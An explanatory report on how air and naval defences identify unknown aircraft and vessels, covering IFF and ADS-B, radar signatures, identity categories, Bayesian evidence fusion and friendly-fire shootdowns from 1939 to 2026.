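# How Military Systems Classify Threats and Misidentify Civilian Aircraft, Ships and Other Objects

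## What it means to identify an unknown aircraft or vessel

In air defence and naval warfare, identification means deciding what a detected object is and whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile. By the start of the Second World War, aircraft flew too fast and too high for people on the ground to recognise them by eye, and they all looked alike on a radar screen. On 6 September 1939, three days after Britain entered the war, British Spitfires shot down two British Hurricanes in what became known as the Battle of Barking Creek. Both sides soon fitted their aircraft with IFF (identification friend or foe), which uses a radio signal to prompt a coded reply from friendly aircraft. A reply can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but silence cannot prove that it is hostile, because an aircraft with a broken set or a light civil aircraft without one will not reply either.

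Sensors have improved greatly since then, but crews still make the mistake. In 1988, an American cruiser's crew mistook the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter. Similar problems arise with boats, small drones and buildings. They also arise with AI agents, which are AI systems that act in other systems or in the world with little step-by-step human direction, because another party's defences may classify their activity as an attack.

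### From echo to weapon

Suppose a warship's radar detects an object 60 nautical miles away, closing at 420 knots. At that speed it will be overhead in about eight and a half minutes, and the crew have less time than that to respond if it carries a missile.

When a radar first detects something, the crew have only an echo, which could come from an aircraft but also from rain, birds or the surface of the sea. US forces follow the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine manual *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), under which a detection becomes a track only after an operator or a computer process has evaluated it. A track is the system's record of one detected object's position, course, speed and assigned identity. From then on the crew watch and argue about the track, and they may never see the aircraft itself.

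Identification attaches an identity to the track. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect senior commanders to delegate the authority to do this, normally down to the tactical level, but warn that the officer there must be able to do it in real time. The label on a ship's screen may also come from outside the ship. NATO's doctrine on airspace control, *AJP-3.3.5*, includes AWACS radar aircraft among the identification authorities. Units that share tracks over a data link may not see the same identification data, because their equipment handles the messages differently.

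Threat evaluation, a separate step that comes next, ranks tracks by the danger they pose. A hostile bomber 200 miles away and flying away may rank below an unidentified aircraft 15 miles away and closing. That ranking is sensible, but it does not make the unidentified aircraft any more likely to be an enemy.

Two further permissions stand between a label and a shot. Commit authority lets a commander get ready, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept or telling a missile battery to track the object and aim at it. Engagement authority lets a commander fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that holding one does not imply holding the other, and that even where a single unit holds both, the decision to engage remains a decision of its own. A senior commander may hand down the power to commit and keep the power to engage, so that a junior command does not escalate a conflict by accident.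 The standard of evidence at this point has its own name, combat identification: a characterisation of the object accurate enough to support a decision to fire. (A new edition replaced the manual in April 2023. For this definition, the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* records a change of verb, from "attaining" to "achieving".)

The crew must also subtract the missile's flight time from their eight and a half minutes. A surface-to-air missile takes about a minute to cover thirty nautical miles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want units to use every opportunity they have time for to resolve doubts about a track before firing. In the example, that may be one or two radio calls.

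### Three questions about one contact

Identifying an unknown aircraft or vessel can involve three separate questions: what type of object it is (such as an airliner, fighter, missile or fishing boat), which side it belongs to, and what its operators intend to do next. People treat these as one question because in easy cases, such as an enemy bomber on a bombing run, all three answers are clear at once.

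An aircraft's identity does not always show whether it is a threat. A defecting pilot flies an enemy fighter without hostile intent. The airliners that hijackers flew into buildings on 11 September 2001 were American civil aircraft used as weapons. An enemy state's airliner may be harmless, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff provide for international air corridors to stay open to civil aircraft, including an adversary's, until the responsible authority closes the route and publishes a notice to pilots.

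Type, allegiance and intent also require different evidence. Size, speed and radar emissions help indicate type, while an IFF reply or a known airfield of departure helps indicate allegiance. A crew can only infer intent from conduct, yet the decision to fire often depends on it. US commanders always keep the right and obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, though they should try to calm the situation first if time permits. A crew may therefore have grounds to fire on something whose type and owner they never establish. In open war, allegiance matters more, because commanders can declare an enemy's forces hostile and attack a warplane for belonging to them, regardless of what it is doing.

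Tactical displays further blur the distinction between allegiance and intent. Under the Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014), the US standard for symbols on maps and screens, the icon in the middle of a symbol shows what the object is, and the frame around it shows, among other things, its identity. That identity combines allegiance and intent, since a track is labeled "friend" because of whom it belongs to but "hostile" because of the threat it poses. A hijacked airliner from one's own side fits both labels, but the frame can show only one.

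### The identity categories

The labels themselves come from a NATO agreement, whose definitions the Department of Defense reproduce.

| Identity category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has yet put the track through identification |
| Unknown | Somebody has evaluated the track and could not identify it |
| Assumed friend | Probably a friend, judging by its characteristics, behaviour or origin |
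| Friend | Belongs to a declared, presumed or recognised friendly nation, faction or group |
| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes friendly forces |
| Suspect | Potentially hostile because of its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality |
| Hostile | Its characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate a threat to friendly forces |

An "unknown" track is one the defender has not identified. Calling it "hostile" requires evidence that it is a threat, and failing to identify it is not such evidence. The definitions list nationality as a ground for calling a track suspect, but not for calling it hostile. Even a hostile label does not necessarily mean that anyone is cleared to fire. Suspect tracks that behave like ordinary traffic have their own labels. A "zombie" is a suspect air track that follows air traffic control rules or a recognised traffic pattern, and a "traveler" is a suspect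 surface track on a recognised route. A defender can therefore record that an aircraft is suspect and also that it is flying just as an airliner would.

Procedural identification and weapons control status can both lead a unit to treat an unknown aircraft as hostile. In procedural identification, a defender judges aircraft by whether they follow the airspace rules on height, route and timing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow units to assume that an aircraft is friendly while it follows the rules, and that it is hostile if it breaks them and nobody has positively identified it by other means (by eye, by IFF, or by matching an authenticated radio report to the radar contact). A lost civilian pilot with a dead radio meets both conditions for being assumed hostile. Weapons control status is the standing instruction to air defence units, and is set to free, tight or hold. Under "weapons tight"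 a unit fires only at targets it has recognised as hostile. Under "weapons free" it may fire at anything it has not recognised as friendly, which largely removes the distinction between unknown and hostile.

Because different data links display identities differently, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise planners to consider using fewer categories to limit confusion and friendly fire. That seems reasonable, but without a "suspect" label, an operator who is uneasy about a track must choose between a label that understates that concern and one that may get someone killed.

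None of these categories is a legal one. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian object as anything that is not a military objective. It defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time. An enemy state's airliner on a scheduled flight is therefore a civilian object, whatever frame the display puts around it. The duty of distinction obliges the parties to a conflict to tell civilian objects from military objectives and to attack only the latter. A separate rule covers cases of doubt.

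### Two ways to be wrong

A false hostile is a civilian or friendly object that the defender labels hostile. A missed hostile is an attacker that the defender labels harmless, or leaves unidentified until too late. The table shows these errors alongside the two correct outcomes, and what happens to each when a crew accepts weaker evidence for a hostile label.

| | Crew labels it hostile | Crew does not label it hostile in time |
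|---|---|---|
| **It is an attacker** | Correct. Weaker evidence: more of these | Missed hostile. Weaker evidence: fewer of these |
| **It is civilian or friendly** | False hostile. Weaker evidence: more of these | Correct. Weaker evidence: fewer of these |

In a hypothetical campaign, 100 aircraft approach, 10 of them attackers, and the crew scores each from 0 to 10 on how much it looks like an attack. If the crew labels every aircraft scoring 8 or more as hostile, it misses 4 attackers and mislabels 1 of the 90 other aircraft. Lowering the threshold to 5 reduces the missed attackers to 1 but increases the mislabeled aircraft to 8. No threshold can eliminate both kinds of error as long as some airliners score higher than some attackers.

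Better evidence can reduce both errors, which is the argument for buying better sensors. Waiting for more evidence can also help, but the crew may then identify an attacker too late to respond, which still counts as missing a hostile.

Command arrangements settle much of this trade-off before any contact appears. Under what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call centralised control, a missile unit must ask a higher headquarters for permission to fire at each track, which makes it less likely to shoot down a friendly aircraft. Under decentralised control, the headquarters watches and steps in only by exception, which makes units more likely to fire on a hostile aircraft or missile as soon as it is in range. Who may give the order also depends on the target. For cruise missiles and drones, the authority goes down to the lowest-level short-range units, while for enemy aircraft it normally stays with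 a sector commander or someone higher. The manual's stated reason is operational necessity. This division also fits the two errors fairly well, because a cruise missile leaves little time and carries nobody, while an aircraft may carry people whom no one meant to kill. Drones fit less well, because a small friendly drone can look identical to an enemy one.

The hardest case in the manual is a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles, possibly with weapons of mass destruction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that a commander may then have to use weaker identification methods, and run a higher risk of friendly fire, to keep a single "leaker" from reaching its target. That is hard to disagree with if the leaker is nuclear. But they weigh only the risk of friendly fire in that passage, and the weaker methods would also put an airliner in the same sky at greater risk.

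### How much the machine does

These systems vary in how much they automate. A system may just display tracks and leave every judgement to the crew, recommend an identity or target for a person to approve, fire unless a person stops it, or fire with nobody able to intervene. A person who must approve each shot is usually called "in the loop", and a person who can only interrupt is "on the loop".

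The degree of automation can differ from one step of the chain to the next. Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, and the land-based Patriot missile system can both assign identities automatically, whether or not a person controls the firing. An officer who approves a shot based on an automatic label therefore controls the firing but has taken no part in the identification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider automatic identification useful when the sky is crowded because it reduces workload and speeds up identification, but they warn that it can also lead to mistaken identity, friendly fire, attacks on civilians, and accidental protection of the enemy.

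(The word "autonomous" is a trap in this literature. In the manual, autonomous operations are what happens when a missile unit loses all communication with its headquarters. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility for its fire, and the term implies nothing about machines.)

Firing without approval is easiest to justify in close-in ship defences. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many navies carry, is meant to hit missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. A missile at 300 metres a second crosses the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, which is too little time for a crew to debate a track. On its automatic setting, the gun therefore searches, tracks and fires by itself. It "fires unless stopped" rather than "fires alone" only if somebody is watching, has a stop control within reach, and can recognise within those few seconds that the target is wrong.

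On 17 September 1994 the Taiwanese frigate *Cheng Kung* was rehearsing an air-defence demonstration in which a Learjet with four civilians aboard towed a target drone on a long cable. The gun was not supposed to fire until the jet had passed the ship. The captain worried that his weapons might fire too late, so he had ordered the crew to set them to engage automatically. The ship's controller then told the pilot to prepare for the pass, and the pilot answered that he was ready. The weapons officer mistook this for clearance and activated the gun. It fired on the Learjet 3.9 seconds before the jet would have passed the ship, killing everyone on board.

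Investigators blamed a series of human errors. The captain had posted no lookout to follow the jet by eye. The officer who should have checked the target on the gun's radar was helping to navigate. Nobody was using the remote panel in the operations room, so the captain could not stop the gun with the panel's disengage button. Taiwan's Control Yuan, the state's watchdog body, censured the military the following March and said that, on the day of the exercise, the navy had asked the manufacturer's consultant to extend the gun's radar detection range. Less than two years after the accident, in June 1996, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6E Intruder that was also towing a target. Its two crew members ejected, and the destroyer picked them up.

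## What sensors and transponders reveal, and how each misleads

A radar gives the crew an aircraft's position and movement, and often little else. To learn more, they can use cooperative evidence, which the aircraft's own equipment provides (such as a transponder's coded reply), or non-cooperative evidence, which its pilot cannot easily hide (such as the aircraft's shape). *Integrated sensing, communications, and identification for low-altitude economy* (Zeng, Wang and Liang, 2026) separates classifying a target, for example as a bird or a particular type of aircraft, from establishing its individual identity. A camera may show that an aircraft is a Boeing 737, but the crew need a transponder code or a readable tail number to find out which 737 it is.

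### IFF replies, military and civil

An interrogator on the ship transmits a short pattern of pulses at 1,030 megahertz, and a transponder in the aircraft replies at 1,090 megahertz. The delay gives the range, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. The content of the reply depends on the mode, which is the type of query the interrogator sent.

| Mode | Users | What the reply contains |
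|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military | Two-digit code for mission or type of aircraft |
| 2 | Military | Four-digit code for the individual aircraft |
| 3/A | Military and civil | Four-digit "squawk" code, normally assigned by air traffic control |
| C | Military and civil | Height, from the aircraft's pressure altimeter |
| S | Mainly civil | A unique 24-bit aircraft address and other data |
| 4 | Military, encrypted | Proof that the transponder holds the current key |
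| 5 | Military, encrypted | The same proof with newer encryption, and more data |

Civil aviation adopted a military system, Mark X, in the 1950s, so a warship can interrogate an airliner's transponder and a bomber can reply as an airliner would. Mark X transponders replied to anyone who sent the right pulses, so an enemy could trigger a reply and use it to locate the aircraft. The British had already done this to German night fighters in the Second World War. German crews switched their sets off, and their own side then fired on some of the aircraft. North Vietnam later tracked American aircraft in the same way. Mode 4, which US forces began to introduce around 1970, added a secret key, so the transponder replies only to interrogations that carry the right code.

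A valid encrypted reply is probably the strongest clue a crew can get, because an enemy would need the current key to forge it. A civil reply is much weaker evidence. *Classi-Fly* (Strohmeier, Lenders and colleagues, 2019), a study for the Swiss armed forces' research agency, points out that pilots set the squawk and the call sign themselves and can change them practically at will. A pilot cannot easily or legally change the 24-bit address, but an engineer can reprogram it, and the US president's aircraft once appeared under the address of an aircraft that did not exist.

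### How a reply ends up on the wrong track

The ship's computer must match each reply to a track. An interrogator beam five degrees wide spans about five nautical miles at a range of 60 nautical miles, and every transponder within the beam may reply. The computer sorts the replies by range and bearing, which works poorly when two aircraft fly close together or one above the other, since the interrogator does not measure height and depends on the aircraft to report it.

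An operator can also cause the error. Suppose he selects a patch of sky around a track and interrogates it, but doesn't move the patch as the aircraft flies on. At 420 knots, the aircraft travels seven nautical miles in a minute. Any later reply comes from whatever has since entered the patch, perhaps a military transport taking off from the airfield below, but the operator may still attribute it to the first aircraft. Attributing a friendly reply to an attacker produces a missed hostile, while attributing an enemy military code to an airliner helps produce a false hostile.

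The computer can also swap labels that it assigned correctly. When two aircraft cross, it may continue each track along the other aircraft's path, and the identities go with the tracks. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported in *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5* that trials of Mode 5 in July 2009 revealed false targets, targets that swapped track identities, and several incompatibilities with the Aegis system on US destroyers.

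A larger trial off the US East Coast in June 2013 went better, with many of the aircraft and ground systems able to interrogate and answer one another. But according to DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, the office's report for fiscal year 2014, Aegis could not take part at first because the published instructions for switching on its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. Some command posts could not pass Mode 5 identities directly over Link 16, the data link on which US forces share tracks. Aegis and Patriot also needed to make fuller use of "lethal interrogation", a final signal sent before firing, which a friendly transponder answers even if its crew have left it on standby.

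### Why a missing reply is weak evidence

If a ship uses Mode 5 to interrogate forty airliners and one enemy bomber, all within range, it gets no replies because none of them carries the key. The silence therefore doesn't help the ship tell the bomber from the airliners. At most, it is evidence that an aircraft isn't a friendly warplane with working equipment.

Friendly warplanes can also fail to answer. The transponder may break down, or the aircraft's body may block its antenna in a turn. Crews also switch transponders off to avoid detection by an enemy. Encryption keys expire, and an aircraft with an expired key cannot give a valid answer. The fault may also be in the ship's equipment, which is harder for the ship's crew to suspect because it makes every aircraft look slightly more hostile at once.

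In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two US Navy Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile during an attack on the carrier's group by Houthi forces from Yemen. The jet's two airmen ejected before the cruiser's missile hit. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet.

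The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Navy investigators found several faults in the ship's IFF. The display showed stale replies and failed to show Mode 5 replies, and the system did not match replies to the tracks on the network through which ships pool their radar data. The people on watch did not know about these faults. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, reports that the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day in the preceding week, when there should have been none. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the two jets carried the label "unknown". The investigators blamed, among other things, an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

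The Navy has not been consistent about how much the equipment mattered. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, but omits the IFF faults. A Navy officer told reporters, including The War Zone, that the IFF problem affected the fleet "across the board", and another said the service had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown. The investigators still judged the captain's decision to fire wrong on the information available to him. That seems fair, since the ship's own log recorded eleven faults a day, which gave the crew good reason not to infer anything from a missing reply.

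### What ADS-B adds

An aircraft with ADS-B broadcasts its identity, position and velocity about twice a second without being interrogated, and anyone with a cheap receiver can pick up the broadcasts. For a crew trying to identify a radar contact, a matching broadcast is a good sign that the contact is a routine civil flight.

Transponder data still come only from the aircraft itself. Strohmeier and colleagues note that the messages are not secured and contain nothing useful about the aircraft's type, operator or purpose, so the receiver has to look up the address in a database. In an earlier study they cite, about 15% of transponder-equipped aircraft could not be found in public data, typically because their countries publish no register. A failed lookup is therefore poor grounds for suspicion.

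The reported position is easier to check. Several ground receivers can time the arrival of the same message and calculate where it came from, whatever position it reports. A ship on its own can compare the reported position with what its radar shows.

### What jamming and false signals do to reported positions

ADS-B positions come from satellite navigation systems such as GPS. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the aircraft loses its satellite position. Spoofing supplies counterfeit signals, which can cause the aircraft to calculate and broadcast a false position, sometimes with no warning in the cockpit. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade body IATA, lists both lost and false ADS-B positions among the consequences of such interference.

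Suppose false signals shift an airliner's reported position 30 miles to the east. A ship's screen then shows a radar contact at the airliner's true position, with no matching broadcast, and a broadcast position 30 miles away, where radar detects nothing. To an operator who trusts the broadcast, the radar contact looks like a different aircraft that is hiding.

This has become common. Across the flights that IATA monitors, the rate of GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights roughly doubled in four years:

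| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 (from August) | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

These figures come from data recorded by the aircraft, so they do not depend on anyone filing a report. They do not show how often false signals deceived an aircraft, and in February 2026 IATA was still developing a measure of that. The available figures for spoofing come from incident reports. Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* puts the rise in reported spoofing between 2023 and 2025 at 193%, against 67% for jamming. Some of the rise in spoofing reports may reflect crews learning to recognise and report it. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, suspected spoofing had been reported on more than 700 flights in Gulf air corridors by March 2026.

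IATA regards military forces as the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation, and many of the worst areas lie around conflict zones. Self-reported positions are therefore least reliable where air defences are most likely to be on alert. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover from interference, long enough for an airliner at 420 knots to fly 210 nautical miles.

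Each ADS-B message includes a measure of its own reliability. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, describes a scale on which 11 means the aircraft is within 7.5 metres of its reported position and 0 means the uncertainty exceeds 20 nautical miles. EASA treats 7 as the threshold between good and bad values. It infers possible jamming only when several aircraft in the same area report poor values after broadcasting good ones earlier in their flights.

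A low value is a reason to distrust the position, but a high value doesn't prove the position is right, because a receiver that has accepted a counterfeit signal can calculate a precise but wrong position. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) describes a method that looks for sudden jumps in position, checks each against the same aircraft's neighbouring reports, and then looks for clusters across several aircraft. On about 607 million reports from Northeast Asia, its detections matched the dates of an official interference warning better than an earlier method's did. The method is useful for mapping interference over months, but a crew with eight minutes to assess a single contact may have no other affected aircraft to compare it with.

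Interference can also degrade the aircraft's own navigation, so that it actually leaves its route, and can cut the text link between pilots and controllers. A defender may then see a wrong position, a departure from the airway and a failure to respond, and treat them as three separate suspicious signs even though interference caused them all. On 3 July, EASA (2026) revised its safety bulletin on interference, adding standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use when it occurs.

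### Speed, height and course

Radar can measure how an aircraft moves without its pilot's help, so movement is hard to fake. It is most useful for ruling out types of aircraft. For example, a contact flying at 600 knots is not a light propeller aircraft, and one hovering at 300 feet is not an airliner.

Speed and course cannot separate types that fly alike. Airliners, many warplanes in cruise and many cruise missiles all fly at roughly 400 to 550 knots. Wind makes them even harder to tell apart by speed, because an airliner flying at 450 knots through the air with a 100-knot tailwind crosses the ground at 550. An aircraft approaching an airport behind a ship also flies towards the ship and descends, much as an attacker might. The Super Hornets near the *Gettysburg* were closing and descending because they were about to land.

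Height is also hard to measure accurately with radar. At 60 nautical miles, an error of half a degree in the radar's vertical angle makes the height wrong by about 3,200 feet. If the error changes from one sweep to the next, an aircraft in level flight can appear to be diving. The Mode C height is usually more accurate, as long as the reply belongs to the right aircraft.

A computer can learn more from an aircraft's movement than a person watching a screen can. Strohmeier and colleagues trained classifiers on 182,325 flights by aircraft in eight categories, including airliners, fighters, tankers and business jets. The classifiers assigned the right category more than 88% of the time using only features such as duration, position, speed and acceleration.

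A ship's crew could not expect the same accuracy. The software had the whole recorded flight to work with, and half the flights in the paper's random sample of ordinary traffic lasted over half an hour. The test set held almost as many fighters as airliners, unlike ordinary traffic. It also contained only aircraft whose transponders were on, and a fighter about to attack a ship is unlikely to leave its transponder on. A single accuracy figure also counts all mistakes equally, although mistaking an airliner for a fighter might kill everyone aboard and mistaking a business jet for an airliner harms nobody.

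### Flight plans and air routes

Airlines file a plan in advance for most flights, giving the call sign, route, altitude and expected times. A defender who has the plan can check whether a flight is due near the radar contact. If one is, and the contact is also on a published airway at a normal altitude, it is much more likely to be an airliner.

The match can fail without anyone doing anything wrong. An airliner that leaves 40 minutes late and cruises at 420 knots will be 280 nautical miles behind its scheduled position. Pilots divert around storms, and controllers offer them shortcuts. Many light aircraft fly without a flight plan. A foreign warship's crew may never receive civil flight plans, or may have only a printed timetable that someone has to search in a dark room and convert from local time.

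So failing to find a matching flight is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, for much the same reason as a missing IFF reply. Finding one is better evidence that the aircraft is civilian, but not proof, because an attacker can also fly along an airway. Defenders give this clue considerable weight under the procedural rules described earlier, by which they may assume that an aircraft is hostile if it breaks the airspace rules.

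### Radar signatures

With enough signal, a radar can measure features of the object itself, such as the spinning blades in a jet engine. When the beam enters the engine's intake, the blades reflect part of it and add a regular flutter to the echo. A fan with 24 blades turning 80 times a second puts a new blade in the beam 1,920 times a second, and the radar can measure that rate. Engines differ in blade count and speed, so the pattern can suggest which family of engine the aircraft has.

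The radar beam must reach into the intake or exhaust, so the method works poorly from the side. The radar also needs a strong echo and must keep its beam on the target for longer than a normal sweep does.

A range profile measures shape instead. The smallest difference in range that a radar can separate is the speed of light divided by twice its signal's bandwidth, or one metre at 150 megahertz. At that resolution, a Boeing 737-800 seen nose-on spans about 40 one-metre steps, and a Super Hornet about 18. The pattern of strong and weak reflections along those steps gives a rough outline of the aircraft, but it changes if the aircraft turns by even a few degrees. Two fighters in close formation can also fill as many steps as one airliner.

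Both methods depend on a library of known signatures. If an aircraft's type is missing from the library, a classifier designed always to choose an answer will return the closest match, which will be wrong. Some military aircraft are also modified airliners. The US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft is based on the Boeing 737 and has the same family of engines, so measuring its engine blades or length will not reliably distinguish it from a civilian 737.

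### Intercepted radar and radio signals

Warships carry receivers that pick up signals from other transmitters. They measure a radar's frequency, pulse length and spacing, and how its beam sweeps, then compare these with a library of known radars. Airliners carry weather radar but have no use for missile-guidance radar, so a missile-guidance signal from an approaching aircraft is about as close as a sensor can get to evidence of intent.

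The absence of a radar signal is again weak evidence, because an attacker may keep its radar off until the last moment or navigate without one. Countries also export their radars, so the same signal may come from an enemy's aircraft or a friend's.

The receiver usually gives a direction but no distance. With an error of two degrees either way, the signal could have come from anywhere in a wedge about four nautical miles wide at a range of 60 nautical miles. If a fighter 100 miles away is on the same bearing as an airliner, its signal can be attributed to the airliner, making the airliner look armed. If there is time, operators can measure the bearing again as the aircraft move and see which track it follows.

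### Cameras and the human eye

Seeing an aircraft identifies its type more reliably than any other method here, and at close range the markings may show who owns it. But at 60 nautical miles, a 36-metre wingspan covers about a sixtieth of a degree, roughly the finest detail a healthy eye can make out, so an airliner is at best a dot. If recognising it takes ten times as much detail, the crew must wait until it is six nautical miles away. An airliner approaching at 420 knots would then reach them in 51 seconds.

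A telescopic camera helps a great deal in clear air but much less through cloud or haze. An infrared camera works at night, but it shows warm shapes, not paint, and many jets seen head-on look like a bright blob with wings.

Fighter pilots can also identify an aircraft by eye. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former pilot said that they usually interrogate the other aircraft by IFF first, then go and identify it visually if no friendly code comes back. The article followed the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, during US operations against Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reported that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that all six crew members ejected safely. The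 cause was still under investigation at the time, and it was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF on. If a Kuwaiti fighter pilot did fire the missiles, he either never got a good look at the F-15Es or misidentified them by eye.

### The clues compared

| Clue | What it proves when it works | Commonest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF reply | A transponder with the current friendly key is nearby | The system attaches it to the wrong track |
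| No encrypted reply | Nothing by itself | The crew take it as a sign of an enemy |
| Civil transponder reply | Some aircraft is sending that code | Military aircraft can send the same codes |
| ADS-B | What the aircraft reports about itself | Interference removes or shifts the position |
| Speed, height and course | The contact is not a type that cannot fly that way | Airliners, warplanes and missiles overlap |
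| Flight plan or air route | A known flight is due at about that place | The flight is late, diverted or not on the list |
| Engine modulation or range profile | Likely engine family or rough size | Poor viewing angle, or a military version of an airliner |
| Intercepted emissions | A known type of transmitter lies in that direction | The signal comes from another aircraft on the same bearing |
| Camera or eye | Type and, close in, markings | The aircraft is too far away until it is too late |

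## How clues become an identity, and how sure a defender must be

A crew usually has several weak clues rather than one decisive one, such as a missing IFF reply, a course towards the ship and a flight that isn't on the timetable. It must combine them into a single label before the object comes within range. Defenders do this using fixed rules, Bayesian probability, a less strict form of probability called evidence theory, or classifiers trained on examples. The result is seldom certain, so they must also decide how sure they need to be before firing.

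### Fixed rules

A fixed rule assigns a label to a track based on yes-or-no answers about it. One example is procedural identification, which is based on whether an aircraft has followed the airspace rules. A tired crew can complete this kind of checklist in seconds, and an investigator can check afterwards whether they did.

Until 1 October 2026, a Polish fighter pilot in peacetime had to fly close enough to an unknown object to see what it was before firing. According to LB.ua's *Польща змінює правила збиття дронів у своєму небі* (2026), the rule was meant partly to protect civil aircraft that could not identify themselves or talk to the military because their equipment had failed. The pilot or his commander may now rely on "positive identification" instead. Notes from Poland's *Poland changes rules of engagement for firing on foreign aircraft* (2026) says this is based on speed, altitude,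 trajectory and other flight data, together with the lack of an IFF reply. Cezary Tomczyk, the deputy defence minister, gave as reasons for the change the growing threat from Russia, experience from the war in Ukraine, and new means of attack, chiefly fast jet drones and cruise missiles, which leave very little time to react.

Press accounts differ on how much evidence the new rule demands. The Insider's *Польские пилоты смогут сбивать чужие самолеты и дроны без визуального контакта* describes several independent signs that agree, such as radar detecting the object, the object entering a closed zone, and Ukraine passing on information that identifies it as Russian. The Kyiv Independent's *Poland to ease rules for shooting down drones, missiles entering from Russia*, citing a Polish broadcaster, reports that a radar reading alone will be enough. In the first account, an airliner with a dead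 transponder would also have to stray into a closed zone and be identified in Ukrainian data as a Russian weapon before it could be shot down. In the second, its safety would depend on how little its radar track resembles a missile's.

Checklists typically fail by counting one cause several times, as when satellite interference alone makes an airliner look suspicious in three ways. They also do not account for how common each sign is among innocent aircraft. If the "lack of an IFF reply" refers only to military replies, every airliner meets that condition. Tomczyk said the military would need a "sufficiently high degree of certainty", but a list of yes-or-no answers does not measure certainty.

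### Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating does measure it. The inputs are the prior, which is the probability that an object is hostile before anyone counts the evidence about it, and two rates for each clue: how often the clue appears on hostile tracks and how often it appears on civilian ones. The output is a new probability:

P(hostile, given the clue) = P(clue, given hostile) × P(hostile) ÷ P(clue)

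Here P(clue) is the overall chance of seeing the clue, on hostile and civilian tracks together.

Suppose that one track in 1,000 is hostile, and that a clue flags 95% of hostile tracks and 2% of civilian ones, which would be very good by the standards of the sensors described above. The table shows the results for 100,000 tracks after applying that clue, and then after applying a second clue with the same rates whose errors are independent of the first's.

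| | Hostile | Civilian | Chance that a track in this group is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first clue | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Flagged by both clues | 90 | 40 | 69% |

After the first clue, 21 of every 22 flagged tracks are still civilian. The clue makes hostility about 45 times more likely, but the starting probability was very small. People often ignore that starting probability and take "the clue catches 95% of attackers" to mean "this track is 95% likely to be an attacker". Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect.

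The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds that a track is hostile start at 1 to 999. The clue is 47.5 times as likely to appear on a hostile track as on a civilian one (95% divided by 2%), so the crew multiplies the odds by 47.5 and gets about 1 to 21. A second independent clue of the same strength multiplies them by 47.5 again, to about 2.3 to 1, or a 69% probability.

These figures assume that the clues are independent. If the second clue comes from another ship that has read the same faulty transponder, it flags exactly the same tracks as the first, and the probability stays at 4.5% despite the second report. In practice, clues often overlap in part. If half of the civilian aircraft flagged by the first clue are also flagged by the second because of the same fault, two flags give a probability of only about 8%.

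If an alert about a coming attack raises the prior to 1 in 20, the first clue alone gives a 71% probability that the contact is an attacker. The crew now has reason to think it is probably an attacker rather than an airliner, although the aircraft, the sensor and the reading are the same as before. This change is right if the alert is sound. If the alert is mistaken, the true probability is still 4.5%, and the crew cannot tell from the screen which is the case. A crew can also go on alert because of the contact itself and then treat the alert as a further reason to suspect it, which counts the same evidence twice.

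Bayesian updating therefore typically fails because its inputs are wrong, not its arithmetic. Attacks are rare, so any prior is partly a guess. The rates at which hostile and civilian aircraft trip the clue may also have been measured in quieter times. If jamming raises the share of civilian aircraft that trip the clue from 2% to 20%, a flagged track in the original example has about a 0.5% chance of being hostile, but a computer that still uses the old rate will report 4.5%.

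### NATO's process for combining identification data

NATO's *STANAG 4162* (2009), since replaced by a later edition, sets out a shared method of this kind for members, called the Identification Data Combining Process. A diagram by Bodenmüller in *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* shows its steps. Each source makes a declaration about the track, such as that its radar signature matches a certain type of fighter. One table gives the probability that the source would make this declaration about each kind of object it can tell apart. Another gives how common each kind is within each class that matters to the defender, such as friendly or hostile aircraft. The computer multiplies the two tables together, then combines the results from all the sources.

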